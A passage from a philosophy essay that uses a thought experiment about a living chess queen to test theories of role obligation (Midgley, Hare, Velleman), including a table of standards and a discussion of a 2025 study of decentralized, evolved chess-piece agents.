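"The queen ought to go to g8" is ambiguous. It may be about the role, which a coin can fill and which has no wishes. Or it may be about the living figure, who can refuse, but for whom being the white queen is only a job she can lose in the middle of a game. The argument for the aunt works only if something is a queen by nature and can also refuse.

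A function-relativist may answer that the carver made this figure to be a queen and didn't make the coin to be anything. That is true, but it is a fact about the carver's plans, so the function-relativist can no longer say that obeying the aunt is part of being a queen. She has to explain again why the carver's plans should matter to the figure.

### Why the rules have a hold on the players

It isn't obvious why the rules of a game bind even its players. Midgley raised this question in *The Game Game* (1974) because Hare had suggested that people have a duty to keep promises only if they have agreed to play the "promising game". She thought this explained nothing until someone said why people have to obey the rules of games. She argued that we can't understand why the rules bind us unless we understand our reasons for playing.

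Midgley says that chess players want the particular kind of contest that the rules of chess shape, so the rules don't frustrate a general desire for mental exercise. Halma, a board game she considers too simple to replace chess, wouldn't satisfy them. There would also have been little point in telling Bobby Fischer, the world champion when she wrote, to calm down because chess was only a game, since it was the business of his life.

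This explains well why the aunt should follow the rules, since they are part of what she wants to do. But it gives the queen no such reason, because she may have no interest in chess. Midgley remarks that compulsion can kill a game, as it does in schools. As Enoch pointed out, even a player needs a reason to be playing, and the queen isn't a player.

Midgley also discusses an image of people as pieces, from Edward FitzGerald's translation of Omar Khayyam. Destiny plays on a chequerboard of nights and days, moving human beings about, killing them and putting them back in the closet. Midgley points out that if there is a game, somebody is playing it for a purpose, "whether the pawns understand it or not", even though the image seems to make life pointless. That purpose may be much more important than the pawns' own. She notes that FitzGerald became so interested in the player's purpose that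 he started arguing with Destiny, which had laid traps along his road and then wanted to call his fall a sin.

The queen could have a similar argument with the aunt, and she might lose. Suppose a kidnapper has promised to free forty hostages if White wins. The queen then has a strong reason to move to g8, even if calling it a duty would go too far. But that reason comes from the hostages, much as the living splint's reason came from the broken leg.

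Midgley's main complaint against Hare was that promising can't be one game among others, because games depend on it. Someone who agrees to play cricket has usually promised, in effect, not to go to sleep in the outfield. She also thought people can't separate their roles the way they can separate cricket from football. She described a physicist who is married, religious and liberal, and who keeps his promises. He has only one life, so he has to fit these things together and decide which comes first when they conflict.

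The living queen has the same problem, and the standard for good chess pieces can't tell her how much being one matters.

### Changing one feature at a time

When the pieces come alive, they acquire wishes and capture becomes fatal. Either change could happen without the other, and considering them separately helps to explain our reactions to the story.

The table below applies four standards to the queen. The first is the carver's purpose, that people should be able to play chess with the set. The second is what the queen herself wants. The third is the constitutive aim of agency, for which the table uses Velleman's proposal that agents aim to do what makes sense to them. The fourth is a modest universal standard, by which nobody has to die for someone else's amusement, but everyone should do a decent person a favour that is almost no trouble.

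| The pieces | Maker's purpose | The queen's own goals | Constitutive aim of agency | Universal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have no wishes | Should go to g8 | No verdict, since it has no goals | No verdict, since it doesn't act | It has no duties, and the aunt may move it |
| Fear capture, which is fatal | Ought to go | Ought to stay | Staying makes sense to her | May stay |
| Enjoy sacrifice, which is fatal | Ought to go | Ought to go | Going makes sense to her | May go, and may change her mind |
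| Find capture painless, and return after each game | Ought to go | Depends on what else she wants | Either could make sense to her | Probably ought to go, as a favour |
| Fear capture, but the family now uses them for draughts | Ought to be playing chess | Ought to avoid capture in either game | Refusing makes sense to her | May refuse to die in either game |

There is little to argue about with ordinary wooden pieces. If the magnet in a travel set is so strong that a player can't move the queen off c4, the queen is defective and the aunt can complain to the shop.

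When the queen comes to fear death, judging her by her maker's purpose still gives the same verdict. The carver wanted queens that go where players put them, so a queen who stays on c4 out of terror fails that purpose just as a stuck one does. This verdict is hard to accept as a moral one because it doesn't depend on what will happen to her on g8.

A queen who enjoys sacrifice raises the questions about willing servants again, but she would also be hard for the carver to make. If she loves any sacrifice, she will throw herself in front of the first pawn that can take her, and the aunt will lose every game. He would have to make her love only *sound* sacrifices. Even then, if the aunt had decided to spare her and win more slowly, she might spoil that win by insisting on the quick one. Her goals would match his purpose only as far as he managed to build it into them.

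Ordinary chess is most like the fourth case. Captured pieces go into the box and are back on their squares the next evening, so "sacrifice" is only a figure of speech. If capture felt like dozing off and the queen knew she would wake up for the next game, refusing would seem petty, especially if the aunt had been looking forward to playing all week.

This is the best case for a function-relativist, because her verdict seems right. To test whether it is right for the reason she gives, suppose the aunt has kept the whole set shut in a drawer for a year as a punishment for losing. The queen no longer seems to owe the aunt a favour, although the carver's purpose hasn't changed.

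In the last case, the family gets tired of chess and uses twelve pieces a side for draughts. The carver made the queen for chess, but her owners now use her as an ordinary draughts piece. If her function followed their use, the move to g8 that she ought to make in Monday's chess game would be illegal in Tuesday's draughts game, because British draughts is usually played only on the dark squares and g8 is light. She would also have new sacrifices to make, since draughts players often give up a piece to draw an opponent's piece out of position. Capture would be just as bad for her on both days, and it is hard to believe that the family's choice of game determines which sacrifices she ought to make.

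In these cases, going by the queen's own goals gives much the same results as the universal standard, so we can't use them to choose between the two. The two standards give different results for the spiteful queen, and for a queen in the fourth case who would lose nothing by going to g8 but can't be bothered. The constitutive aim rules out very little because a queen can usually make sense of either choice, as we would expect from Setiya's objection.

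The universal standard is also the only one of the four that gives the players any obligations. If every piece on the board is alive, the aunt and her nephew shouldn't be looking for the prettiest checkmate. FIDE rules allow them to agree to a draw or the nephew to resign, and either would end the game at once with the queen and the rook still alive.

### Pieces with drives of their own

Software can give chess pieces something a little like wishes. *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kofman, Campitelli and Levin, 2025) tested whether a side could play passable chess with nobody in charge. Stockfish, a powerful chess program, played white, while each black piece worked out its own preferred move.

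The black pieces had very simple minds, if they had minds at all. Each could see only a few squares in every direction. It couldn't remember earlier moves or plan ahead, though it could tell the others where it had seen the enemy king. Its main drive was hunger, which grew with every move since its last capture. Capturing a more valuable piece satisfied more of that hunger, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen 9.

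In the basic version, any piece that could capture something tried to, and the program gave the move to the one that had gone longest without capturing and moving. If there was nothing to capture, undefended pieces under attack moved first, and pieces avoided squares where an enemy could take them.

The researchers then let these policies evolve. Each team had thirteen adjustable settings, called genes, that controlled things like how far its pieces could see and how much hunger or danger influenced them. Over 500 generations, the program bred new teams from the ones that won the most games, with occasional random mutations.

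Kofman and colleagues tested their pieces against a deliberately weakened Stockfish. Pieces that moved at random won none of their 50 games, the basic version won about 20%, and the best evolved team won 44%. Stockfish played its third-best move against the basic version and chose at random between its second- and third-best against the evolved teams. Kofman and colleagues put its strength at about 300 in the first setting and 500 in the second on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players. They gave their own pieces an average rating of 750 and a maximum of 1050, about the level of a human novice.

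The maximum is hard to reconcile with the win rate. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1050 should score about 96% against one rated 500. The pieces drew some games by stalemate, but even if they had drawn every game they didn't win, the best team would have scored only 72%.

Campitelli, a former competitive player who has coached chess for 15 years, thought the pieces played like a clever six-year-old who had just learned the rules. They were excellent at noticing captures but poor at finishing games. They often crowded round the enemy king until it had no legal move, and the game ended in a draw by stalemate.

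If White's pieces followed the basic policy in the aunt's position, they wouldn't play the sacrifice. They have nothing to capture. The pawn on g7 is attacking the knight, which has no defender, so the knight would move first. It might land on f7 and begin the slower win, but only by luck. The queen would stay on c4, because nothing is threatening it there and Black's rook could capture it on g8.

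Kofman and colleagues note that what a piece wants may conflict with what suits its team, for example when the team could use it as a sacrifice. Evolution reduced this conflict. In the most successful teams, hunger had almost no influence on which piece moved, and the pieces became more likely to move to squares where an enemy could capture them, though they still fled when attacked.

A function-relativist might see the evolved pieces as support for her view. They descend from many generations of winning teams, so on a selection account their purpose is to win, and selection has weakened the drive that got in the way. But winning teams were selected only because the researchers chose to reward wins. If they had rewarded teams for keeping their pieces alive, they would probably have bred pieces that avoid danger, and avoiding danger would then have been the pieces' purpose. In either case,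 we can learn from the results which settings serve the chosen goal, but we can't conclude that a hungry piece wrongs its teammates.

It is also doubtful that these pieces can have duties. Kofman and colleagues say they mean "goals" only in the cybernetic sense, in which a piece can have goals without knowing it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses an ordinary chess computer, which considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best. We can explain what the computer does without treating it as an agent, and by some standards more simply, even though picking a move sounds like making a choice. The same seems true of a piece that adds up a score for each of its moves.

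Better pieces wouldn't do much to change this. Suppose the queens in a later version understood sacrifices but refused to make them, and their teams lost more games. The aunt would then know that a refusal was likely to hurt her chances of winning, but she would still have to give the queen a reason to make the sacrifice.
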